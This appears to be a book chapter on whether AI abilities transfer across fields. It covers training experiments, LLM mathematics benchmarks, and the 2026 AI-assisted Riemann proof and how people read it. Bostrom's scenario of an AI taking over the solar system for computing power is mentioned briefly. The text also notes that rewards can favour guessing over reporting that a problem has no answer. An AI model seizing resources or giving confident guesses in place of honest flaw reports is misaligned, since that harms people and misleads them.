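Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran an experiment much like those that test whether chess lessons improve children's mathematics. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, and the other practised by reinforcement learning, in which it was rewarded for correct answers. They tested both on mathematics, on other reasoning (science, medicine, coding and planning), and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

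| Average score (%) | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 in place of 51.0, but the four scores behind that average come to 51.0.)

Imitation and reinforcement learning both helped with other reasoning, but imitation badly damaged performance on tasks needing little reasoning. Among existing models from other developers, all eight trained by imitation had also got worse at these simpler tasks, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning had improved.

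These averages probably exaggerate the transfer. About two-thirds of the reinforcement-learning gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the average gain was about 10 points. The planning questions were multiple choice, so 10.7% is probably worse than guessing, and much of the improvement may have come from learning to give an answer in the expected form. The averages may also exaggerate the damage from imitation for the same reason. On a test of telling facts from fabrications, the imitating model's score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

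Huan and colleagues also calculate a *transferability index*, the average relative gain on other tasks as a percentage of the average relative gain in mathematics. The index is very unstable when a model starts from a low score, because gains are measured relative to that score. Two versions of the imitating model averaged 45.3% and 45.2% on other reasoning tasks, but their indices were 69 and 742.

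Later work suggests that imitation can transfer better than this. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that performance in other fields can fall early in training, then recover and improve. Huan and colleagues trained on their examples for only one and a half passes, so they may have stopped too soon. Ren and colleagues also found that poor solutions hurt transfer, while long, verified ones helped. But the models became less safe as their reasoning improved, so the gains still didn't extend to every area.

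### Separating the training method from the data

If a model gets better at coding after practising mathematics, it may have learned something from the mathematics that is useful for coding, or reinforcement learning on almost any problems might have had the same effect. To find out which, researchers need to vary the problems while keeping the training method the same.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Domains Interact* with Qwen3-4B-Base, a smaller model from the same family. They used reinforcement learning to train four copies, each on 5,000 examples from a different field. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles covered 36 other types. The table shows the improvement on each test in percentage points.

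| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +26 | +9 | +9 | +4 |
| Science | +21 | +27 | +4 | +2 |
| Logic | +24 | +13 | +77 | +3 |
| Puzzles | +18 | +19 | +13 | +27 |

The model improved almost as much at mathematics after training on logic as after training on mathematics, but it improved greatly at logic only after training on logic. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because the model's earlier training had included a lot of mathematics but few logic problems of this type, so practice of any kind helped it use the mathematics it had already learned, while it still had to learn how to solve the logic problems.

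Some of these gains, too, may have little to do with reasoning. The model trained on mathematics rose from 10.7% to 19.6% on the science test, still below the 25% expected from guessing. It rose from 40.6% to 66.3% on the mathematics test, but in another team's tests, described below, the same model scored 71.6% on those problems before any training. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a Qwen3-4B model rose from 13% to 65% on the same problems after practising finding counterexamples. The paper attributes the improvement to transfer because its training data didn't teach the tests' answer formats. Even so, starting scores of 13%, 41% and 72% for such similar models suggest that the testing procedure can matter as much as the training.

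In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied both the problems and the reward. They again started with Qwen3-4B-Base and used 5,000 prompts in each run. The conversation score is how often another language model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics | Coding | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
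| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Mostly science | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Mostly science | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training the model on conversation improved its mathematics about as much as training it on mathematics did. Formatting explained little of this, since reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% of answers. Most of the gain on checkable tasks also came within the first 1,000 prompts, which is very few for teaching a model much mathematics. So reinforcement learning seems mainly to have helped the model use abilities it already had. Training on mathematics was still slightly better for the hardest contest problems, where the model got 14.3% right, compared with 11.7% after training on conversation.

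Both the training prompts and the type of reward affected the conversation score. Switching from mathematics to conversation prompts raised it by 27 points when the reward model stayed the same. Using that reward model instead of an answer check raised it by 13 points when the prompts, which were mostly scientific, stayed the same.

These results fit poorly with a simple version of Karpathy's explanation, because the model got better at mathematics without anybody checking its answers during training. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning, in which case it was doing some of the checking. The results in the other direction fit Karpathy's view better, since conversational ability lagged far behind when the model practised with checked answers.

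The direction of transfer is still in dispute. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds that mathematical training helps in every other field tested, while training in other fields does little for mathematics or makes it worse. Its figures are accuracy levels that a statistical method can guarantee, so they may not match ordinary test scores. The order of training can also matter. Yang and colleagues' science model scored 38% on science, but only 25% after further training on mathematics. Training on mathematics first and science second gave 41%.

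Even chess training may make a language model slightly better at other tasks. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that adding chess to a model's training in mathematics and coding improved its coding scores, and that models trained on chess got better at logic puzzles. Deep Blue could not have benefited in this way because it could only play chess.

All this evidence comes from small models and short training runs, and the leading laboratories may use thousands of times as much computing power. But it does suggest asking whether a model practised the type of problem involved in a new feat. A high score on one unusual type it has practised, like the logic problems about liars, is weak evidence of other abilities. Doing well in a field it read about but never practised is better evidence of breadth.

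### Good and bad at different kinds of mathematics

AI models' ability can be uneven even within a single field, such as mathematics. *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, by the mathematics professor Vatter, describes two models that solved five of the six problems in a contest for the world's best school students and failed the hardest one, as nearly all the students did. Yet Vatter finds that such models often get basic logic wrong in a way that his own students don't.

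In August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems, the mathematician Timothy Gowers noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that the most famous results by language models were nearly all examples or counterexamples. Disproving a claim about all objects of some type takes only one counterexample, while a proof has to cover every case.

Gowers didn't think this distinction was the real explanation, because proving a theorem also involves looking for things that might exist, such as a useful intermediate statement, and the same claim can often be written in either form. He suggested that models do well because they know a lot of mathematics and can try many approaches quickly. These strengths suit some ways of finding examples, such as trying standard objects one after another or picking an object at random. They are less suited to methods such as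 making a guess, working out why it failed and using that to make a better one, which require a sense of which direction is promising.

He called this sense a "nose" and thought that people still had the better one. It matters because it reduces the number of paths to search. Suppose a search offers ten options at each step. If the solution is eight steps away, there are up to 100 million paths, which a computer can easily try. At 20 steps there are 10²⁰, which is too many. A mathematician who can discard all but two options at each step would have only about a million to consider.

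Gowers based his view partly on his own experience with ChatGPT, which kept reducing his question to a narrower one without making progress. He also suggested why models might be slow to develop a sense of which approaches are promising. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models can't learn from them, and a fast system has little need to avoid dead ends. Rewarding the final answer makes this worse, because an attempt that succeeds after many detours gets the same reward as a direct one. He suggested penalising models for exploring too many dead ends.

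In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, Schneier (2026) similarly sorted the results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticised some coverage for portraying Gowers as a sceptic, although he called the results extraordinarily impressive and expected rapid improvement.

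Two of his observations went out of date within months. He had argued that models couldn't yet be better than people at every part of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would produce a flood of results. In October, Mint reported that an internal OpenAI model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems and then several hundred more open problems in a few weeks. The same article credited AI with proving the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof of the full hypothesis followed in November. Both theorems cover infinitely many cases, so his observation that the most famous AI results were nearly all counterexamples no longer holds.

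Gowers's explanation may still be right, because a model can also find a proof by trying many approaches. He said he would be convinced that models had caught up if one produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method he had never thought to try and opened up a new line of research. Mathematicians would have to judge this by looking at how the proofs work, not by counting solved problems, and Gowers admits that it would be hard to rule out that the key idea was already in the training data.

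### Noticing that a problem is flawed

A research mathematician also needs to recognise when a question makes no sense. In *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this separately from problem solving. They gave 11 models 340 hard problems, mostly at graduate or research level, and 99 flawed ones that they had rejected while collecting problems. The flawed problems contradicted themselves, lacked an assumption or had more than one answer, and a model had to point out the flaw to get one right. The table gives average scores over three attempts for five of the models.

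| Model | Hard problems solved (%) | Flaws noticed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4 | 41.4 |
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 43.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4 | 26.6 |
| GLM-5 | 9.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0 | 2.7 |

GLM-5 solved a third as many hard problems as Gemini 3 Pro but detected more flaws than any other model. These models date from 2025 or early 2026, so newer ones may do much better at both tasks. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Qwen3-235B, because most of the hard problems were included only if it and other large open models had failed to solve them.

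Across all 11 models, scores on the hard problems correlate at 0.81 with scores on 702 separate, easier ones, but at only 0.45 with scores on noticing flawed problems. With so few models, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8. If 0.45 is right, a model two standard deviations above average at solving hard problems would be expected to be only 0.9 standard deviations above average at noticing flawed ones.

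Solving hard problems and noticing flaws also respond differently to extra computing power. When OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B reasoned for longer, the share of hard problems it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 18.5% to 29.7%. The share of flaws it noticed fell from 60.6% to 55.6%, but that is a difference of only five problems and could easily be chance. Among standard Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, each larger model solved more hard problems, while scores for noticing flaws fell from 11% to 5% and then rose to 28%.

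People's abilities are uneven too. Son and colleagues also gave 79 problems to five human teams, who had about four and a half hours. A team of researchers with doctorates solved fewer than the best teams of undergraduates with experience in mathematical contests. Son and colleagues attribute this to the format, since contests train people to find short solutions quickly, while researchers usually spend much longer on problems in a narrow specialism.

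Son and colleagues don't explain why models don't get better at noticing flaws as they get better at solving problems, but rewards may be part of the reason. In one of Yin and colleagues' training set-ups, a wrong answer scored 0 and a response with no final answer scored −0.5. A model that correctly replied that a question had no answer could therefore score lower than one that guessed. Companies may use better rewards, but if every problem in a training set has an answer, training never rewards a model for replying that a problem has none.

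This is a fair test of Karpathy's explanation. Developers can collect flawed problems, label them and reward models for spotting the flaws, so the skill is checkable even if few developers have trained models for it. If he is right, models trained this way should quickly get better at noticing new kinds of flaw. If they learn to spot only the kinds they practised, the skill will look more like solving logic problems, where models improved greatly only with practice on logic.

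## Worked case: what the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Within days, some people cited it as evidence that AI would soon outdo the best humans in almost every field, while others thought it showed only that AI had become very good at mathematics.

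### What Alpöge and Claude proved

The hypothesis is about prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a well-known formula estimates how many there are up to any number x. Up to a million, the formula gives about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, a difference of about 130.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked this error to the inputs at which a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. These inputs are complex numbers, which have two parts. If the first ("real") part of one of them is β, it can add an error that grows roughly like x to the power β. Riemann's hypothesis was that β is one-half for every zero that matters here. If so, for every x above about 2,700 the error stays below

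√x · ln x / 8π

which is about 550 when x is a million. Without a proof, mathematicians could check this for very large numbers but couldn't rule out a much bigger error further along.

The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes a similar claim about narrower groups of primes, such as those ending in 3. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford quoted in Hindustan Times, calls the generalised version "vastly more important".

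The argument adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. To show that a list of points is short, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated root at every point on the list. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats, so if each point is a root repeated ten times, the list has at most ten points. Mathematicians can use derivatives to find how often a root repeats, but they can't differentiate whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes Alpöge's substitute for differentiation as a long chain of mathematical transformations.

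Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since explained the core of the argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one central idea is a conflict between divisibility and size. As a simple example, a multiple of 2¹⁰ is either zero or at least 1,024 in size, so any smaller multiple must be zero.

### How mathematicians checked the proof

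Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel could have a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

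A proof checker can't verify that the formal statement is really the Riemann hypothesis, so people have to check that. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof the next day. Two of the checkers they used have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. A supposed refutation spread widely on social media, but it hasn't persuaded the experts, as Singal explains in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* (2026).

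The length of the code is a poor guide to the difficulty of the proof. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes an analysis that found the final argument takes up 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, many of them established theories that nobody had written in Lean. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version with about 76,000 lines. On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, posted a six-page account for human readers, which MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes.

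### Other AI results in mathematics

If this had been AI's only major success in mathematics, it might have been luck, or the problem might have happened to suit the method. But it was one of a series in 2026:

| Month | Result | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős unit distance conjecture resolved | OpenAI |
| July | Jacobian conjecture disproved | Anthropic |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem solved | OpenAI |
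| October | Several hundred results released together | OpenAI |
| November | Riemann hypothesis proved | Anthropic |
| December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture disproved | OpenAI |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's internal model showed in September that the equations can break down. That result also owed a lot to people. The European Mathematical Society (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's paper acknowledged joint work by mathematicians and models, and followed a strategy close to one three mathematicians had suggested. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, working with Claude, released what Understanding AI calls a stronger solution, in which the breakdown needs no outside force.

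Understanding AI counts 706 results that OpenAI released in October, while Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* counts 377. The results included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that β always stays below some fixed number less than 1, without requiring β to be one-half. Superinteressante says that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University later condensed the argument to half a page.

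The smooth Poincaré conjecture is that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) describes six papers, dated 4 December, in which another internal OpenAI model constructed "exotic" spheres that match continuously but not smoothly. The main result, which has a Lean proof, is a counterexample, like most of the AI successes that Gowers discussed.

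So the ability extends to more than one problem, branch of mathematics and company. But all six rows of the table cover mathematics, so they don't show whether it extends to other fields.

### What people concluded

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his argument in the newsletter thezvi. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. He compared the proof to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which isn't weapons-grade but comes from a process that might soon produce uranium that is.

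This argument assumes that the training and search behind the proof will work in other testable fields, and that AI research is testable enough. The earlier training experiments give the first assumption some support, since small models that practised mathematics also improved at coding. The second is true of parts of AI research. A researcher can measure within hours whether a change makes a small model train faster, but may have to wait months to learn whether it helps a large one, and may never get a clear answer about whether a model's goals are safe.

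Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew the wider conclusion that a lack of intelligence no longer keeps models from greatly surpassing people in every field. He says the remaining obstacles are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Raj 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). He points out that models began to master the hardest problems in a school mathematics contest in late 2024, and that big advances in coding, cybersecurity and computer use followed over the next two years.

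His argument assumes that fields can be ranked by intellectual difficulty, and that a system that can handle the hardest can handle all the others once it has the right information and tools. This is roughly true of people but, as earlier chapters showed, not of machines. We would also expect the history Wang describes if companies had simply trained models hard on mathematics first and on coding and computer use next. And in some fields, know-how and experimentation may be most of the work. A chemist who lacked both would be lacking in ability, not just held back by practical obstacles.

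There is also some doubt about how difficult the hypothesis is. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that many experts spent little time on it directly because they saw no clear way to begin, so the often-cited 167 years of failure may overstate its difficulty. Alpöge has said that it "should be easy" and that he expects most of his argument to turn out to be unnecessary, according to Hindustan Times.

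Understanding AI raised the possibility that the ability hardly extends beyond abstract fields. The astrophysicist Adam Frank had made a stronger version of this case before the Riemann proof, in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026). He argues that mathematics, like chess, has formal rules that suit machines, whereas progress in other sciences depends on experiments whose results nobody can derive from axioms. Frank is right that a model can't deduce the result of a new experiment, but neither can a physicist, and a model that chose better experiments could still speed up a science. The comparison with chess also fits Deep Blue better than it fits a language model, which can at least attempt a task in biology.

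### The mathematicians' objections

Several mathematicians accept that the proof is correct but object to how Alpöge released it or doubt that it achieved what they wanted. The Algorithmic Bridge collects some of their reactions. Radziwiłł said that mathematics is about asking why, and that the proof doesn't answer this. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. In The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, compares the work to strip-mining, which takes all the fruits and leaves the landscape barren.

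These criticisms distinguish convincing others that a theorem is true from explaining why, two abilities that a human mathematician usually needs at the same time. Until recently, nobody could convince others of a hard theorem without explaining it. Lean makes this possible, so a proof is now weaker evidence of the ability to explain. Mathematicians also build theories, inventing concepts such as negative numbers that make new questions possible. James Maynard of Oxford told Hindustan Times that it was too early to say how much of the proof was a breakthrough of this kind and how much used existing techniques.

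The evidence on explanation has improved since then. Holtz's six pages and Rubinstein's 15 steps suggest that the code contains ideas people can understand, although Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that Rubinstein's longer account, at 265 pages, was still incomplete. He wrote it with help from Claude and two other AI systems, so models are contributing to the explanation too. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, called the announcement an event of enormous historical importance in its statement of 4 December, *Ενημέρωση για τα Προβλήματα της Χιλιετίας* (2026), and expected the road to full human understanding to be laborious.

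The Algorithmic Bridge makes a different objection, that proving the hypothesis doesn't make anyone Riemann's equal, because he had to come up with it. That is fair, but few mathematicians have ever posed a problem that stayed unsolved for so long, so not having done so is weak evidence that a person or a machine lacks ability. A better test would be whether mathematicians choose to work on questions that models propose.

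### Who or what performed the feat

Saying that "AI proved the Riemann hypothesis" leaves out much of what made the proof possible. In Alpöge's account, which thezvi quotes at length, he had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting. He guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem, and Claude then "far outpaced" him. He says that Claude suggested, for example, how long the chain of transformations should be, and that there were tens of such moments. He admits in a footnote that he isn't yet expert in the parts that Claude worked out.

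Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Alpöge hasn't revealed his prompts or how much computing power he used. He had told an interviewer after graduating in 2014 that he dreamed of solving this problem, and had spent years learning the tools he might need. MeteoWeb says that he used an internal version of Claude between 6 October and 16 November. The proof therefore came from a leading specialist using a model that the public may not have, a proof checker and an unknown amount of computing power. Someone who buys a Claude subscription gets only the model, and perhaps a weaker version of it.

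The shorter proof gives a little more evidence of what models can do with less help. According to ITHome, Claude wrote all the code for it, with people giving direction and advice. An outside user said he had completed about 70% of a short version with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, using one agent on a $100 subscription. But both efforts started from a proof already known to be correct. Shortening a proof is far easier than finding one, so these results are evidence that models can handle the mathematics, but much weaker evidence that they could have discovered the proof unaided.

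To measure Alpöge's contribution, researchers could give the same model a different open problem several times, with and without a specialist's guidance, and compare the results. The Riemann hypothesis is no longer a fair test because its proof is public.

Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge later said the 250,000-page count for Claude's write-up of the proof was a joke. Many reports, including the one in Hindustan Times about Alpöge's career, said that Claude couldn't write up the proof and had produced that many unreadable pages, which would have been a strong example of jaggedness. Alpöge did say that he couldn't produce anything readable, but this is much weaker evidence about Claude's writing than 250,000 bad pages would have been.

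### Whether anyone chose the problem in advance

An earlier chapter showed that picking the most impressive result from many tasks exaggerates ability. This objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis than to most AI feats, because people had singled it out in advance. In December 2024 Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved it, and by then at least two people had bet on whether there would be a proof by the end of 2026. Understanding AI also mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI takes over the solar system to get enough computing power for a proof. But Bostrom's example is about a dangerous way of pursuing a goal, so it doesn't show that he considered a proof a warning sign.

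The several hundred October results are harder to interpret, because a count of solved problems means little without the number attempted. The Clay institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems give a fairer count, because the institute fixed the list in 2000 and failures can't be left out. People had solved one before 2026, and mathematicians and AI systems have now solved two of the other six, both within three months. That is a remarkable success rate for problems this hard, even if companies tried and failed at the other four.

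### What forecasters expected

Hardly anyone expected a proof this year. Thezvi reports that the forecasting site Metaculus had projected a proof in 2035 just before the announcement, and in the 2040s as recently as July. Tao had suggested perhaps 2050 only 35 days before the announcement. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

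A few people predicted it correctly, including an X user who in July named 21 November as the date. But with so many predictions online, some will be right by luck, and in the same post the user predicted that Gödel's theorem would be overturned in February 2027. Claude did no better than people did. Asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and said any estimate above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated.

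A surprising success should change our minds, but we have to be careful about what we conclude from it. Suppose a forecaster starts with three possibilities. The numbers are invented, but they make the overall chance of a proof 10%, matching the superforecasters' estimate.

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of a proof in 2026 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing very fast in most fields | 10% | 30% | 30% |
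| AI is advancing very fast mainly in mathematics | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| AI is advancing more slowly in both | 80% | 5% | 40% |

To get the last column, we multiply the two numbers in each row, which gives 3%, 3% and 4%, and divide each product by their total of 10%. The probability of fast progress in most fields triples, so Yudkowsky and Wang are right that the proof is evidence for it. But the probability of fast progress mainly in mathematics also triples, because the proof was equally likely in both cases. However surprising the proof was, we need results from other fields to determine which of these two is true.

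People who already expected rapid progress have less reason to change their minds. Mowshowitz says he mostly didn't update, because earlier mathematical results had already prompted most of the change in his views. Traders on one prediction market raised the chance that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

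### What related models do in other fields

Since the model behind the proof was internal, the available scores are for related and competing models. The leading companies' public models are strong across a wide range of tasks compared with other models. In the general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which Hindustan Times cites, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both score higher than Meta's best model. We would expect this from the general factor described in an earlier chapter, but it doesn't show how close models are to the best people in any field.

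Coding is the nearest field to mathematics, and FrontierCode 2.0 is a hard test of it. Cognition, which makes AI coding tools, launched the test in October. It grades an AI-written change to a program on whether the project's maintainer would merge it, so the code must do more than run. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) gives Fable 5.2 a score of 49.1%, the best in its comparison. This is a good result, but the public model closest to the one that worked on the Riemann proof still falls short on about half of the test. Wang places everyday engineering far below the proof in difficulty, so from his ladder we would expect a higher score.

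Protein design is further from mathematics. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that its general-purpose models used reasoning and code to design new proteins, which is usually done with specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets. According to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), about one design in nine bound to its target.

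A success rate of 11% can be very useful in a laboratory, though it would be terrible for advice that people follow without checking. If each design had an independent 11% chance, a batch of 20 would contain at least one success about 90% of the time. This result counts against Frank's view that ability in formal mathematics has little to do with the physical world. However, it is weaker evidence of breadth than it appears, because specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. It also comes from OpenAI's models, so it supports a claim about the leading models in general more than one about Claude.

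The third result bears on Yudkowsky's concern about AI research. On 22 November OpenAI published a record of its models' *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual relationship between loss and computing power would have suggested a slowdown.

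OpenAI has therefore become much better at training models. But the record doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI and how much from researchers or larger budgets. OpenAI's post *Perplexity and Intelligence* says that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests that it hadn't yet done so. An experiment comparing research teams with and without the newest models would be more informative.

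| Result | What decides whether it is right | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann proof | A proof checker | Hours |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Whether a maintainer would merge the change | Longer than running a program |
| Protein designs | A laboratory binding test | Much longer than a proof check |
| Pretraining loss | A calculation on unseen text | Short, once a model has been trained |

Protein design is the best evidence of breadth in this table, because it involves a different subject and a physical test. FrontierCode adds some, because a maintainer judges qualities such as clarity that a simple program test would miss. The loss record adds very little, because developers train these models to predict text. All four results have a fairly definite answer, so they fit Yudkowsky's claim about testable tasks well. They can't support Wang's claim about every field, because none of them involves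 work such as running a school or settling a dispute, where people may disagree for years about whether someone did it well.

### The four inferences

Leading models, working with specialists and plenty of computing power, will very likely solve more famous mathematical problems. An OpenAI model disproved the Poincaré conjecture in question two weeks after the Riemann proof. We should be much less confident that a public model will solve such a problem for someone without expertise. A year of serious but unsuccessful attempts at the remaining Millennium problems would lower the first estimate, and a comparable proof by an amateur with an ordinary subscription would raise the second.

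The model is also likely to perform well on other tasks with quick, definite tests, and the proof makes this more likely. For tasks without such tests, the proof should raise our estimate of the model's ability somewhat, but we should still put the probability that it matches the best people at no more than one-half. That probability should rise a lot if, in several such fields, experts judging blind preferred a model's work to that of leading people. Yudkowsky's narrower claim would become less plausible if heavy training failed to produce large gains in a field whose tests are accurate and easy to run.

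The proof gives almost no reason to trust a model on easy questions. A proof checker can throw out a model's failed attempts, but a person who asks the same model one question gets one attempt and no checker. Humanity's First Exam is better evidence. When Claude Fable 5.2 was asked several versions of an easy question repeatedly, it often failed to answer correctly at least once. Near-perfect scores on repeated attempts at a random sample of ordinary questions would justify more trust.

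As for influence, the proof has no immediate practical use, and Alpöge chose the problem and decided when to publish, waiting until the day after Anthropic went public. The proof has attracted attention, but there would be better evidence of the model's own influence if organisations began giving it money to spend or decisions to make because of the proof.

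## From ability to income, office and power among people

Ability predicts some kinds of influence better than others, so we have to choose a measure, such as income or political office, before estimating how much influence a gifted person will have.

*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) collects correlations between intelligence and many kinds of success, each from a study that combined earlier results. The table applies the formula for predicting one ability from another to four of these correlations, to predict the success of someone four standard deviations above average in intelligence.

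| Measure of success | Correlation with intelligence | Expected standing | Chance of reaching the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational status | 0.43 | +1.7 | 25% |
| Productivity of a group the person leads | 0.33 | +1.3 | 14% |
| Income | 0.20 | +0.8 | 6% |
| Popularity in a group | 0.10 | +0.4 | 3% |

People with extraordinary intelligence are therefore about six times as likely to have a top income, but 94% of them won't have one. This fits the small overlap between the most able children and the highest-earning adults. The estimates assume normal distributions and a link between intelligence and income that is equally strong all the way to the top, which may not be true.

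Intelligence can be related to income without being clearly related to wealth. Among 7,403 Americans, intelligence correlated 0.30 with later income, according to a figure in a Macmillan textbook. *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007), which used data from the same survey, reported that each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year after adjusting for other factors, but found no clear relation between IQ and wealth. Wealth also depends on inheritance and on how much people save. However, if the adjustments included schooling or income, the study would have missed any effect intelligence has on wealth by raising them.

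### Whether the highest earners are the most intelligent

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the cognitive ability of about 59,000 Swedish men, measured by a compulsory military test at 18 or 19, with their wages over 11 years around the age of 40. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2% (Linköping University, 2023).

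An average intelligence one standard deviation above the mean is higher than a correlation of 0.20 would predict for the top 1% of earners. On a normal curve, their income averages about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the predicted average intelligence would be only +0.5. However, the average stopped rising, which is surprising.

Luck could explain this. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. Very skilled people are rare and usually succeed anyway, so early luck helps them little. Moderately skilled people are common, and a few of them reach the top because of a lucky start. If this effect is strong enough, the most successful people are less skilled on average than people who are slightly less successful.

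Luck can have the same effect if some people take bigger risks. Suppose 100 skilled fund managers each earn 10%, while 100 reckless ones each bet everything on a coin toss, so that half double their money and half lose it all. The 50 best results all come from reckless managers.

But researchers have not found the plateau in neighbouring countries. Terviö's *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023) repeated the analysis with 336,000 Finnish men. The Finnish curve nearly matched the Swedish one up to the top tenth of earners, where it steepened instead of flattening. Men in the top 1% of earners averaged the 80th percentile for ability, 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings.

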